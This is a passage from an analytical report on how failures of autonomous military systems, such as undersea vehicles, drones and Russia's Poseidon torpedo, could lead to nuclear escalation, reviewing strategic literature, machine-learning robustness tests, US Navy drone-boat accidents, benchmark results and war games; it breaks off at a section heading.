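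Finally, a government may believe that an attack is under way without deciding to use nuclear weapons. If it has other submarines safely at sea, it can wait for more information. The pathway becomes dangerous when B thinks it cannot wait.

### Conventional operations against entangled forces

The next pathway is inadvertent escalation, which can happen without a malfunction. The vehicle keeps its distance as ordered, but B detects it and mistakes it for the start of a disarming attack.

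In his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, the American political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union could escalate towards nuclear use without either side intending it. The Soviet navy kept many of its missile submarines in northern waters, guarded by attack submarines and surface ships. A NATO campaign against the Soviet fleet there would have sunk or threatened missile submarines too. NATO could have seen this as ordinary naval warfare, while Moscow saw a threat to its nuclear deterrent. Posen thought this misunderstanding was likely because armed forces tend to prefer offensive operations, each side finds it hard to tell offence from defence, and wartime leaders have only a confused picture of events.

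In 2018, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended the argument to sensors and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If one state attacks another's early-warning satellites to weaken its missile defences, the victim may think the attacker is blinding it before a nuclear strike. Acton called this "misinterpreted warning". He also described a "damage-limitation window", in which a state that relies on vulnerable sensors to find and destroy enemy nuclear weapons may feel pressure to act before it loses those sensors, even if it doesn't expect a nuclear attack.

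In the invented case, one shore station in B transmits orders to both its attack submarines and its missile submarines. A wants to cut off the attack submarines, so it sends autonomous munitions to destroy the station. B's missile submarines then also stop receiving orders, which is what B's leaders would expect to see in the first hour of an attempt to disarm them.

A munition could also hit such a station by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues worry about an autonomous weapon that strikes part of a regional command system linked to the nuclear command system, and about autonomous cyber tools that "stumble into" sensitive nuclear networks. The introduction to a 2026 roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes the wider point that a victim could easily misread attacks on dual-purpose systems, especially early in a war.

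But human commanders could order all of this without autonomy. During the Cold War, crewed American submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines, and no nuclear war followed. If the problem is A's decision to follow B's deterrent, A would have to change the order, because better software in the vehicle would not help. Autonomy matters mainly because it allows far more trailing and removes the captain's judgement. A might have a dozen crewed submarines fit for trailing but could build hundreds of autonomous vehicles, so B would meet them constantly. A captain who notices that the target has turned for its protected home waters can break off, while a vehicle will do so only if its makers foresaw the situation or it happened to learn the right response in training.

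Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies cyber operations, concludes in her abstract in the Texas National Security Review's *Roundtables* that entanglement and complexity increase the potential for inadvertent escalation or accidental nuclear use. She also raises the possibility that entanglement encourages restraint. An attacker who knows that a network also serves nuclear forces has a reason to leave it alone, but this restraint depends on knowing what the target does. A munition trained to home in on a certain type of transmitter will not distinguish one that also carries nuclear orders unless someone has put that transmitter on its list of forbidden targets.

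### Fear for the second strike

The collision might also change B's behaviour, even after everyone has accepted that it was an accident. B now knows that A can find and follow its missile submarines. If B's leaders conclude that A could sink them all, they may adopt riskier nuclear postures. Horowitz and colleagues list several, including keeping weapons on higher alert, giving field commanders authority to launch, automating more of the launch process and planning to strike first. These changes would leave less margin for error when the next malfunction occurs.

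A simple calculation shows why fear matters so much. When B's leaders consider a drastic step, they could act when there is no attack and cause harm H, or wait when the attack is real and suffer a loss L that acting would have prevented. Acting has the lower expected damage only when the probability they assign to an attack exceeds H / (H + L).

Suppose the step is a conventional strike on A's anti-submarine ships, and that ordering it wrongly would do B 100 units of harm. If B has other submarines safely at sea, waiting might do it only 10 units of harm. The threshold is then 100/110, or 91%, which is above the 86% belief from the crisis collision. If the damaged submarine was the only one on patrol, waiting might do 50 units of harm, and the threshold drops to 67%. The 86% belief now exceeds it, even though B's evidence about A's intentions is the same. For a nuclear strike, the harm from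 ordering it wrongly would be enormous, which pushes the threshold close to certainty unless B's leaders believe they are about to lose their whole deterrent.

#### Could autonomous systems really find everything?

Horowitz reviews the reasons for concern. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, and software could combine several sources of data fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. Sensors placed in advance in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines.

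There are strong technical reasons to doubt that autonomous undersea vehicles could hunt down missile submarines. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a navy trying to sink one would have to have sensors where the submarine is, identify it, track it while passing data to other vehicles, and bring a weapon within range. This can take hours or even days. Cheap undersea vehicles have short-range sensors and run down their batteries. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature can stay out far longer, but they are too slow to follow a submarine. Underwater messages travel only short distances at low data rates, and surface relays are easy to jam.

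A also has to sink all four of B's submarines, because even one survivor could destroy cities. If A has a 90% chance of completing each of those four steps, its chance of sinking a given submarine is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the attempts are independent, its chance of sinking all four is about 19%.

Assuming that the attempts are independent favours B. If all four submarines share a design and A's network has learned to recognise a sound they all make, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. The chance of sinking all four could then be much closer to 66%. Attacking would still be a reckless gamble for A, but a one-in-three chance of keeping their deterrent may not reassure B's leaders.

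Mobile missiles on land are also hard to find. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's influential argument that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable relies partly on satellites that pass over roads about every 24 minutes, as Horowitz and colleagues explain. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres in that time. An attacker could use drones to watch the roads between satellite passes, but the defender would shoot at them and set out decoys.

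These objections suggest that a disarming strike would be unlikely to succeed. They weaken the case for this pathway less, because it requires only that B's leaders fear such a strike. A single collision at the ice edge might frighten them more than a technical report could reassure them, even though the collision would show only that one vehicle had kept contact with one submarine for a while.

#### Horowitz's argument about confidence

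Horowitz predicts that insecure nuclear-armed states will take more risks with AI. The more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways, because it gains little from a faster but less reliable system.

Horowitz finds some support for his argument in American and Russian choices. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said he wanted the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, particularly for nuclear missions, while Russian sources have talked of uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees itself as weaker in conventional forces. He expects that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be similarly tempted to automate.

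This evidence is thin, and Horowitz calls the matter an empirical question for the years ahead. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so by most outside estimates it should feel secure. One could defend the prediction by saying that Russia's leaders feel insecure anyway, but the argument is circular if the only sign of their insecurity is that they build risky weapons. A proper test would need separate evidence of how leaders rate their own forces. Regime type could also explain the contrast between Russia and the United States, since Horowitz argues that autocrats may want automation because they distrust their own soldiers.

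The prediction also concerns AI in nuclear forces, such as early-warning systems, so it doesn't cover A, whose conventional vehicle caused the collision. A government that is very confident in its own nuclear deterrent might worry too little about sending large numbers of partly tested vehicles to pursue another country's deterrent forces.

Horowitz also argues that the danger is greatest when enthusiasm for a technology is high enough for armed forces to deploy it while it still has serious faults. Early in a technology's life, people often overestimate it and trust it when they shouldn't. After some failures they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, until experience brings their beliefs into line with its performance. On this account, very slow technical progress would be fairly safe because armed forces would not deploy the systems, and very fast progress might be fairly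 safe because the systems would soon become reliable.

Several companion essays in the roundtable bear on his argument, although their abstracts do not present them as replies to him. Herbert Lin attributes the American military's optimism about new weapons to psychology, a "can-do" culture and competition for money. If he is right, even a state with a very secure second strike may deploy unreliable systems too early. Rose McDermott emphasises overconfidence and other biases among leaders who face few domestic constraints. Such leaders might misjudge both their country's deterrent and the machines meant to protect it, so they may not make a simple trade-off between security and risk. Schneider argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A state could therefore fear losing the means to send orders to its submarines, even if nobody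 can find the submarines themselves.

Cameron Tracy's contribution to the same Texas National Security Review issue is more reassuring. He traces how analysts reassessed Russian hypersonic missiles, ballistic missiles and glide bombs after Russia used them in Ukraine. Weapons that had seemed revolutionary became a normal part of the fighting. If autonomous submarine hunters follow the same course, fear of them should fade with experience. But no country can gain experience of a disarming strike without attempting one, so fear of that use may last longer.

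### Action at machine speed

Autonomous systems can act faster than people can supervise them. Suppose state B protects its missile submarines with autonomous vehicles that attack anything that strikes a submarine. When one of state A's autonomous vehicles does so, B's vehicles destroy it and then attack two others nearby, which A has programmed to defend themselves. If each exchange takes a minute and a message takes an hour to reach either capital, sixty exchanges could take place before any leader hears of the first. By then both sides have taken losses, and neither knows which side started the fighting.

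Speed could also affect leaders before any such clash. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government that expects to lose a conventional war quickly may fear it will not have time to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It could respond by delegating authority or planning to strike early. Some Chinese scholars have written of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. One side's haste can also make the other hurry. Automation may give one side more time to think, but if both sides use it to react sooner, both may have less time.

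This argument is weakest where it moves from fast weapons to a fast nuclear decision. Sixty exchanges between undersea vehicles do not oblige anyone to launch a missile within the hour. Horowitz notes that governments already plan for conventional defeat and for decisions under severe time pressure, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He adds that software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to judge whether the warning is real. The objection is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command links, because B's leaders do have less time if the fast fighting is destroying the system they would use to order retaliation.

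In the original collision, slow communication does more harm than fast action. The accident takes a few seconds, but B's captain may not report it for hours, and A may not learn of it for a day. The leaders could use that time to reflect if they knew what had happened, but A sees B's forces moving and doesn't know why. A crisis at sea could therefore escalate even if no machine acted unusually fast.

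### Uncrewed nuclear weapons and Poseidon

In the remaining pathway, the autonomous system that errs is carrying a nuclear weapon. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish launch platforms, such as bombers, which can return to base, from delivery vehicles, such as missiles and torpedoes, which cannot. An uncrewed platform on patrol is a particular worry because nobody aboard has physical control of the weapons. If its radio link fails, only its software can keep it from straying or crashing. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, which gained access to its technology. The loss would have been far more serious if the drone had carried a nuclear bomb.

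Endurance is the main attraction of such platforms. Crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of about 40 hours, but an uncrewed aircraft that could refuel in flight might stay up for several days. A country that feared a surprise attack on its airfields could keep part of its deterrent in the air. Horowitz accepts that this might strengthen the second-strike capability of a state with few nuclear weapons, though he thinks most countries will refuse to give up that much control.

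Russia's Poseidon is a delivery vehicle, and most public information about it comes from Russian officials and media. Janes, citing Russian state media, describes a nuclear-powered vehicle 24 metres long with a two-megaton warhead, which would navigate autonomously to a coastal city at up to 107 knots and avoid defences on the way. Army Recognition's *Russia may begin first sea trials of Khabarovsk nuclear submarine in 2026* puts its speed at only 60 to 70 knots. Estimates of its length range from 16 to 24 metres.

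President Vladimir Putin said that a submarine launched a Poseidon in the October 2025 test and that the torpedo's reactor then ran for "a certain amount of time", according to TWZ's *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025). This does not establish how far it travelled or how well it steered. The submarines that would carry it are easier to verify. The Russian navy received the first, *Belgorod*, in July 2022, and it can reportedly carry up to six Poseidons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrades to Russia’s Nuclear-Capable Submarine Fleet*. The second, *Khabarovsk*, was on trials in the White Sea in August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited in The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026).

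Poseidon's degree of autonomy is unclear. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to take simple, fairly direct routes because these are more reliable. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. Poseidon may therefore use little machine learning, and its main dangers could come from distance and poor communication.

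Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon is slow enough that a war could end while one was still travelling to its target. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. At the 107 knots in Russian media reports, it would still need about 27 hours. If Russia and the United States agreed to stop fighting ten hours after a launch, a Poseidon moving at the lower speed would have about 31 hours left to travel. If Russia could not recall it, or if the recall message did not get through, a nuclear explosion could restart the war.

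An accidental war is harder to imagine with Poseidon, because a government that launches one at a city has already decided to use nuclear weapons. An error could influence that decision only if the weapon were already in the water. Horowitz says that Russia could in theory station Poseidons near a foreign coast for years, and there are reports of a seabed launcher. In the invented case, B might respond to the collision by sending such a weapon to wait off A's shore. If its navigation failed and it drifted towards a naval base, A would have to decide whether the two-megaton weapon was off course or heading for its target.

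Tests carry a smaller risk of the same kind. Asia Times cites Maxim Starchak's observation that Russia is not obliged to notify the United States of Poseidon tests, so American forces may have to determine whether a launch is a test. The same article reports continuing doubts about whether the weapon is viable, but these are only partly reassuring because a weapon that works poorly is more likely to end up somewhere unexpected.

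### The sceptics' case

Caitlin Talmadge, who studies nuclear strategy, argued in a 2019 article on emerging technology and escalation that technology seldom causes wars to escalate by itself. Drawing on the Cold War, she found that it more often contributes through strategic choices leaders have already made, and that leaders who want a risky option tend to seek technology that provides it. Her argument fits the collision well if A decided to follow missile submarines, and it puts most of the responsibility on that decision. It is less persuasive if A's leaders had ordered the vehicle to follow only attack submarines and it misidentified its target, because the risk then came from something they had tried to rule out.

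In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND challenges the idea that AI will make nuclear forces visible. He argues that AI can also help states deceive each other, so war may become more confusing instead of more transparent. B could fill the sea with decoys that sound like its submarines. This would make a disarming strike harder and reduce the fear of one, which drives states to riskier postures. But the false signals would also cause vehicles to make more mistakes, and B would find those mistakes harder to interpret.

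Others emphasise how difficult it is to disarm a large nuclear force. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should not try to preserve a significant ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack by destroying China's weapons first. They thought China could protect enough of its force to defeat such an effort, which would also add to the pressure to escalate. If China's leaders agree, the loss of a single submarine should not panic them. China's arsenal has grown since then, which strengthens the argument for China but not for Pakistan or North Korea.

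Uncertainty may also make both sides careful. Horowitz suggests that decision-makers who are aware of AI's risks may think harder about where they use it. If A's admirals don't trust their vehicles near ice, they can keep them away from it. If B's leaders know that such vehicles often go wrong, they have a reason to wait before calling a collision an attack. This caution depends on people knowing that the machines are unreliable, and Horowitz says they are least likely to know this when a technology is new.

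Experience in Ukraine gives the sceptics some support. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that cyber weapons, precision missiles and other new technologies have not yet contributed to nuclear escalation there, even though Ukraine has struck Russian bomber bases with drones. It also warns that it is too early to draw a firm lesson.

Sceptics can also point out that five things have to go wrong. A vehicle must fail near nuclear forces, the other side must misread the failure, it must respond forcefully, the owner must escalate in turn, and someone must choose to use a nuclear weapon. If, purely for illustration, each step has an average probability of 7.5% in a given year, multiplying them gives a yearly risk of about one in 420,000.

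That multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, but a crisis makes all of them more likely at once. More vehicles are at sea, suspicion is higher and leaders feel less able to wait. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis year, and that each step has a probability of 30% in those years and 5% in the others. The average for each step is still 7.5%, but the yearly risk is about one in 4,000, roughly a hundred times higher than multiplying the averages would suggest. Almost all of that risk falls in the crisis years. Decades of harmless accidents in calmer times would therefore be weak evidence that a similar accident in a crisis would also end harmlessly.

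## Tests of autonomous systems in unfamiliar conditions

Most of the pathways from an autonomous system's error to a nuclear crisis begin when the system fails where its owner expected it to work. Researchers have tested machine-learning software in new conditions, mainly with civilian equipment, and found large performance losses in target recognition and much smaller ones in flight control.

### Recognising vehicles and ships

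Synthetic aperture radar produces detailed images of the ground through cloud and in darkness, so it would suit a drone looking for mobile missile launchers. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology used it to image 40 types of civilian car, bus and truck from the air in five kinds of scenery. The best of the ten recognition methods they tested identified 96.4% of vehicles when the training and test images came from the same mix of scenes. When they trained the methods on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on images from a city, a factory and a wood, accuracy fell to between 12.9% and 33.6%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

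In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) looked for the cause by training another network on the simple scenes and testing it on 77,791 pictures from the new ones. Shaya then repeated the exercise with either the vehicle or its surroundings blanked out.

| Pictures used for training and testing | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
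| Vehicle blanked out | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Surroundings blanked out | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In familiar scenes, the network could usually name the vehicle from the background alone, because it had learned which background went with which vehicle. In new scenes, relying on the background led to mistakes, and accuracy rose when Shaya removed the background. The network was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so the background explains only part of the loss in accuracy. Trees and buildings also hide vehicles or add their own reflections. Shaya's study is a preprint by a single author, but its result for pictures with the background left in falls within the range that Liu and colleagues found.

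This shortcut is an old problem. In the 1990s the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, mostly in one grass field. Networks now score about 99% on it. Researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were relying on the grass in the images, and Shaya's network still scored 73.3% with the vehicles blanked out.

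A drone may also look down at a familiar vehicle from an unfamiliar angle. In Shaya's tests, networks scored 57% on average when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Training on pictures from more angles did not help if the total number of pictures stayed the same.

Shaya then gave the network pictures from the test angle for all but a few vehicles. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had no pictures of any vehicle from that angle. The network mostly mistook the few for vehicles it had already seen from that angle. An army could easily be in this position with a rival's new missile launcher, since it will have many pictures of ordinary trucks and few of the launcher.

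Liu and colleagues found that their best networks still performed well when the radar switched to another frequency band or polarisation. But even a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images identified only 16.8% of vehicles in new scenes when Shaya tested it.

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European research institutes and defence companies, did a test closer to military use in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They took publicly available detectors trained on civilian pictures and ran them on 3,316 video frames of people, tanks and other vehicles in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find each person or vehicle, not identify its type. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 for average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and lower when it raises more false alarms. On a stricter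 version of the measure, none reached 10 for small objects seen from the air.

Liezenga and colleagues concluded that military training data are still essential. However, they did not test a detector trained on such data, so the low scores may partly reflect how hard small or half-hidden objects are to find. Some detectors also scored lower because the boxes they drew around tanks left out the gun barrel, an error that would hardly matter in use.

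Infrared detection can fail more completely. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that the pixels a detector marked overlapped with the real targets by 29% to 61% on three common sets of images, but by 0.1% on satellite images of tiny ships. Switching from those three sets to images taken from orbit is a drastic change, and a careful navy would retrain the detector first.

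### Finding a position

A vehicle that loses satellite positioning has to work out where it is from its own sensors. For *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) drove a half-tonne robot along six routes in Quebec over a year and recorded 64 kilometres of data. They then ran nine navigation methods on the recordings. The simplest used only wheel rotation and motion sensors, and its average error was 3.6% of the distance travelled. Methods based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, were more accurate, and their performance changed little with the seasons.

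The three methods that used cameras were less accurate on average than the one that used the wheels. One of them, cuVSLAM, had an average error of 8.7%, although its developers had reported 0.29% on a standard benchmark. Two of the three became significantly worse after summer.

Most of these methods are handwritten software, so their results are only indirect evidence about learned behaviour. DROID-SLAM, which refines its estimate of the route with a neural network, had an average error of more than 13%, but a handwritten radar method did about as badly. A program that tried to correct the radar method's map by recognising places the robot had already visited added an average of 44 percentage points to the error. Forest roads look alike, and most of the 9,860 matches the program made in 48 runs were false. Replacing machine learning with handwritten rules would therefore not make unfamiliar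 terrain safe.

*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) describes a milder failure caused by learned perception. The software located a drone by comparing the buildings below it with a map. On one flight, it briefly found the right position, then lost it when its neural network mistook patches of snow for buildings. It recovered later in the flight.

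Drones can also navigate well without satellites. In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), the winners of a competition run by Germany's innovation agency report flying drones autonomously for more than a kilometre with a typical position error below 11 metres. The batteries ran low before the error became a problem.

### Learned flight control

Learned controllers, which turn sensor readings into flight commands, have coped with new conditions better than learned perception.

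- In *RAPTOR* (2025), researchers flew small drones with a single learned controller in gusts of up to 10 metres per second, loaded one with water bottles and hit others with a tool. The controller also flew a type of drone outside the range in its training. It had trained on flights of only five seconds but stayed stable on longer ones, so its errors did not build up as they do in the worst case for imitation learning.
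- In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone whose controller had trained only in simulation steered between pillars outdoors, in three layouts, with a 100% success rate. It ended 2.27 metres from its goal on average when it judged its position by camera, and 0.81 metres away with satellite positioning.
- In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), researchers trained a controller in simulated winds of up to 12 metres per second and tested it at 13 to 15. It beat a conventional controller in all 90 trials, with an average error of 1.30 metres against 5.19. The researchers attribute much of that gap to the collapse of the conventional controller and call their own result "graceful degradation".

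Feedback probably explains part of the difference. A drone blown off course can measure the error and correct it within a fraction of a second, but a network that mistakes a missile launcher for a timber truck gets no signal that it was wrong. These small civilian drones are physically similar to many military ones, so the results should apply fairly well to how military drones fly. They don't show whether a drone will follow the right target.

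### Robot foundation models

Robot foundation models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them on many tasks, hoping they will also be able to do new ones. Most tests involve picking up and moving household objects, which is very different from combat, but these tests let researchers change one condition at a time.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six such models completed an average of 58% of simulated tasks after researchers moved the camera and 60% after they changed the robot. Different lighting had little effect. *RoboLab* (2026) also reports 90–100% success under changed lighting, but success often required the camera on the robot's wrist to stay close to its usual position. Moving a camera changes how an object's place in the picture relates to the movement needed to reach it, while dimmer light does not. Refitting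 a camera at a slightly different angle could therefore impair a system more than nightfall would.

Tests on physical robots show similar weaknesses. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested two models in 200 trials, ten for each combination of model, task and condition. Both did well with normal images and much worse under most camera faults. When one camera's images arrived late during a short task, one model still succeeded every time, while the other went from succeeding in eight of ten trials to four, a drop that could be partly chance.

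Success in unfamiliar conditions also depends on the task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot with its camera in an unfamiliar position succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand. A new training method raised this to 14. With the same training, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid.

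A system's success rate can stay the same while its results in individual cases change. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a model in 80 simulated household episodes, then repeated them with the camera at a slightly different angle. The model succeeded 59 times in each set, but four of the original successes became failures and four of the failures became successes. A military mission that had succeeded in rehearsal could likewise fail after a similarly small change.

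Training in more varied environments improves performance in unfamiliar ones, with diminishing returns. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), models trained on 5 simulated kitchens succeeded in 29.6% of trials in new kitchens. The success rate rose to 39.6% with 25 training kitchens and 44.7% with 2,500.

Newer training methods also bring quick gains. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model's score on a set of long tasks it had not practised rose from 0.4% to 39.0% after researchers trained it on other tasks. In a different simulator with a different robot, its success rate rose from 10.7% to 39.9% for picking up objects, but only from 13.0% to 17.0% for aligning blocks.

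A simulator can be an unfamiliar environment for models trained on real robots. In *MESA* (2026), three such models completed fewer than 2% of intermediate steps in a simulator. The researchers caution that this does not establish how the models would perform in reality. Success in a simulator would not establish that either.

### The US Navy's drone boats

Armed forces publish few results from their own trials, but Reuters reported on two accidents with US Navy boats in 2025 after obtaining videos and speaking to a dozen people familiar with the programme. In July, during a test of autonomous boats off California, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The two boats came from rival American manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone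 Boat Collision off California* (2025), the moving boat approached at high speed.

A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing another autonomous BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The captain was thrown into the water and rescued, and declined medical attention.

One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

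Nobody in the Reuters report blamed a learned component or unfamiliar waters, so the accidents are weak evidence about distribution shift. Based on the public evidence, they show how hard it is to connect one company's boat to another company's software while people work nearby.

It remains unclear why the moving boat did not avoid the stalled one. Its sensors or learned software may have failed to detect the drifting hull, or a communication failure may have kept an order to stop from reaching it. Outsiders also cannot calculate an accident rate from two accidents without knowing how many hours the boats ran.

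### Unfamiliar rules, from SAIL-ON to ARC-AGI-3

Autonomous systems may also encounter changes in how the world works, such as an opponent adopting new tactics. In 2019 DARPA invited proposals for SAIL-ON, a programme on this problem. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), DARPA wanted AI that would act sensibly when its assumptions about the world stopped being true, and considered this a key requirement for military use.

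In one SAIL-ON test, an independent evaluator changed the board game Monopoly partway through a run of 100 games and kept the change for the rest. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that won 76% of games when nothing changed, 29% with the hardest version of one kind of change, and 82% with the hardest version of another. Its accuracy at detecting changes ranged from 32% to 90%.

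*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a military scenario in which an agent earned half marks for detecting the novelty and aborting its mission. An agent operating near nuclear forces would often deserve full marks for aborting.

General-purpose models have recently become much better at working out new rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into small turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning by trying things. People can solve all the games. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

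That score comes from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward its own notes. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features had tripled an earlier model's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The standard harness is therefore the fairer basis for comparing models. The gap also shows that a test measures a model together with the software around it, so a navy that changes that software needs to test the system again.

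The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months is strong evidence of progress in handling unfamiliar situations. These games are hard to solve by recalling training examples. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. An agent that can work out a new situation as it goes depends less on training data from that situation, which weakens any argument that learned systems will always fail outside familiar conditions.

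The benchmark leaves out much of what makes a military environment difficult. ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, and the model receives accurate information about the state of the game. In the earlier example, sound bent by meltwater gave the undersea vehicle a false distance, and better reasoning would help only if other evidence suggested that the sonar reading was wrong. The games also do not advance until the model acts, and no opponent changes the rules to defeat it. Mistakes in the games are harmless, so the model can explore by trial and error, but an undersea vehicle cannot safely identify a submarine that way.

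Speed is already a practical obstacle. In *MESA*, researchers also used GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to control a simulated two-armed robot. Over 1,450 trials, the model typically took 13 times as long to compute the robot's movements as the robot took to make them, so it could not have controlled a real robot in real time. A designer could use such a model for less urgent decisions and a faster controller for steering, but someone would then have to test the combination.

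### What tests leave out

Most of these tests are too small to reveal rare failures. The robot that succeeded with the laptop lid in 30 of 30 attempts could still fail up to about 10% of the time, by the rule of three. Large test sets can also be misleading. Shaya's 77,791 test pictures show only 40 types of vehicle in three new kinds of scenery, so they amount to far fewer than 77,791 independent samples.

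None of the perception, navigation or flight tests included an opponent who adapted to the system. If patches of snow can make a drone lose track of its position, an enemy who learned this could lay white sheets along its route. A test can include known tricks, but an enemy can invent new ones after seeing the system in use.

Testers can also overlook conditions, even common ones. Most software that detects drones by camera has been developed and tested only in clear air, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026). *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that picks the most informative trial to run next, which researchers evaluated with more than 700 physical trials on each of three tasks. The method reduces the amount of testing needed, but it can choose only among factors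 that someone has listed.

In the Quebec forest, one radar method stopped early in 17% of runs, mostly at a single creek crossing. As the robot tipped downhill, the radar scanned the ground on one side and the sky on the other, which left the software with too few points to match. Someone listing test conditions in a laboratory would probably have included snow and darkness but overlooked that creek crossing.

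## War games and survey experiments on escalation

When an autonomous system fails near another country's forces, people decide whether the failure becomes a crisis. Researchers study such decisions with war games and survey experiments. In a war game, players act as officials or commanders in an invented crisis, and the organisers tell them what happens next. In a survey experiment, people read versions of a short scenario that differ in one detail, then answer questions about it. War games show how a group reaches a decision through argument, while survey experiments are better at isolating causes because the versions are assigned at random. Some researchers combine the two by running the same game many times with random changes.

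War games and survey experiments cannot show how a vehicle would behave in unfamiliar water, because the organisers have to specify that behaviour themselves. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) at RAND added autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and combat statistics. Players could learn how to use such vehicles, but only ones that performed as the new rules assumed.

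*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a game about long-range autonomous underwater vehicles in a conflict over Taiwan. The vehicles looked promising for surveillance before the fighting and for swarming attacks in narrow passages, but vulnerable in the shallow, constricted Taiwan Strait. These findings are informed judgements about where a navy might want such vehicles, and they cannot replace trials at sea.

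### RAND's game with autonomous forces

In 2020 Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which draws on a war game about a conventional conflict with autonomous forces. Players chose how much freedom to give their machines and used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

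The most interesting result for nuclear crises is that players used autonomy settings as signals. An opponent cannot see a software setting, so a government has to announce it and hope to be believed. If the signal works, it is because the government has given up some control over its own forces, and it has done so when tension is high and the other side is most likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

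Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a situation. A captain might turn his ship away to show that he does not want a fight, but an autonomous vessel that had learned to chase retreating craft, as in the earlier example, would follow him.

This was a single exploratory game, with no comparison group that faced the same crisis with crewed forces. It shows one way fast machines could cause escalation, but not how likely that is or whether crewed forces would have done better. The organisers also decided how quickly the machines would act, so the finding about speed depends partly on their assumptions.

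### An autonomous weapon that kills by mistake

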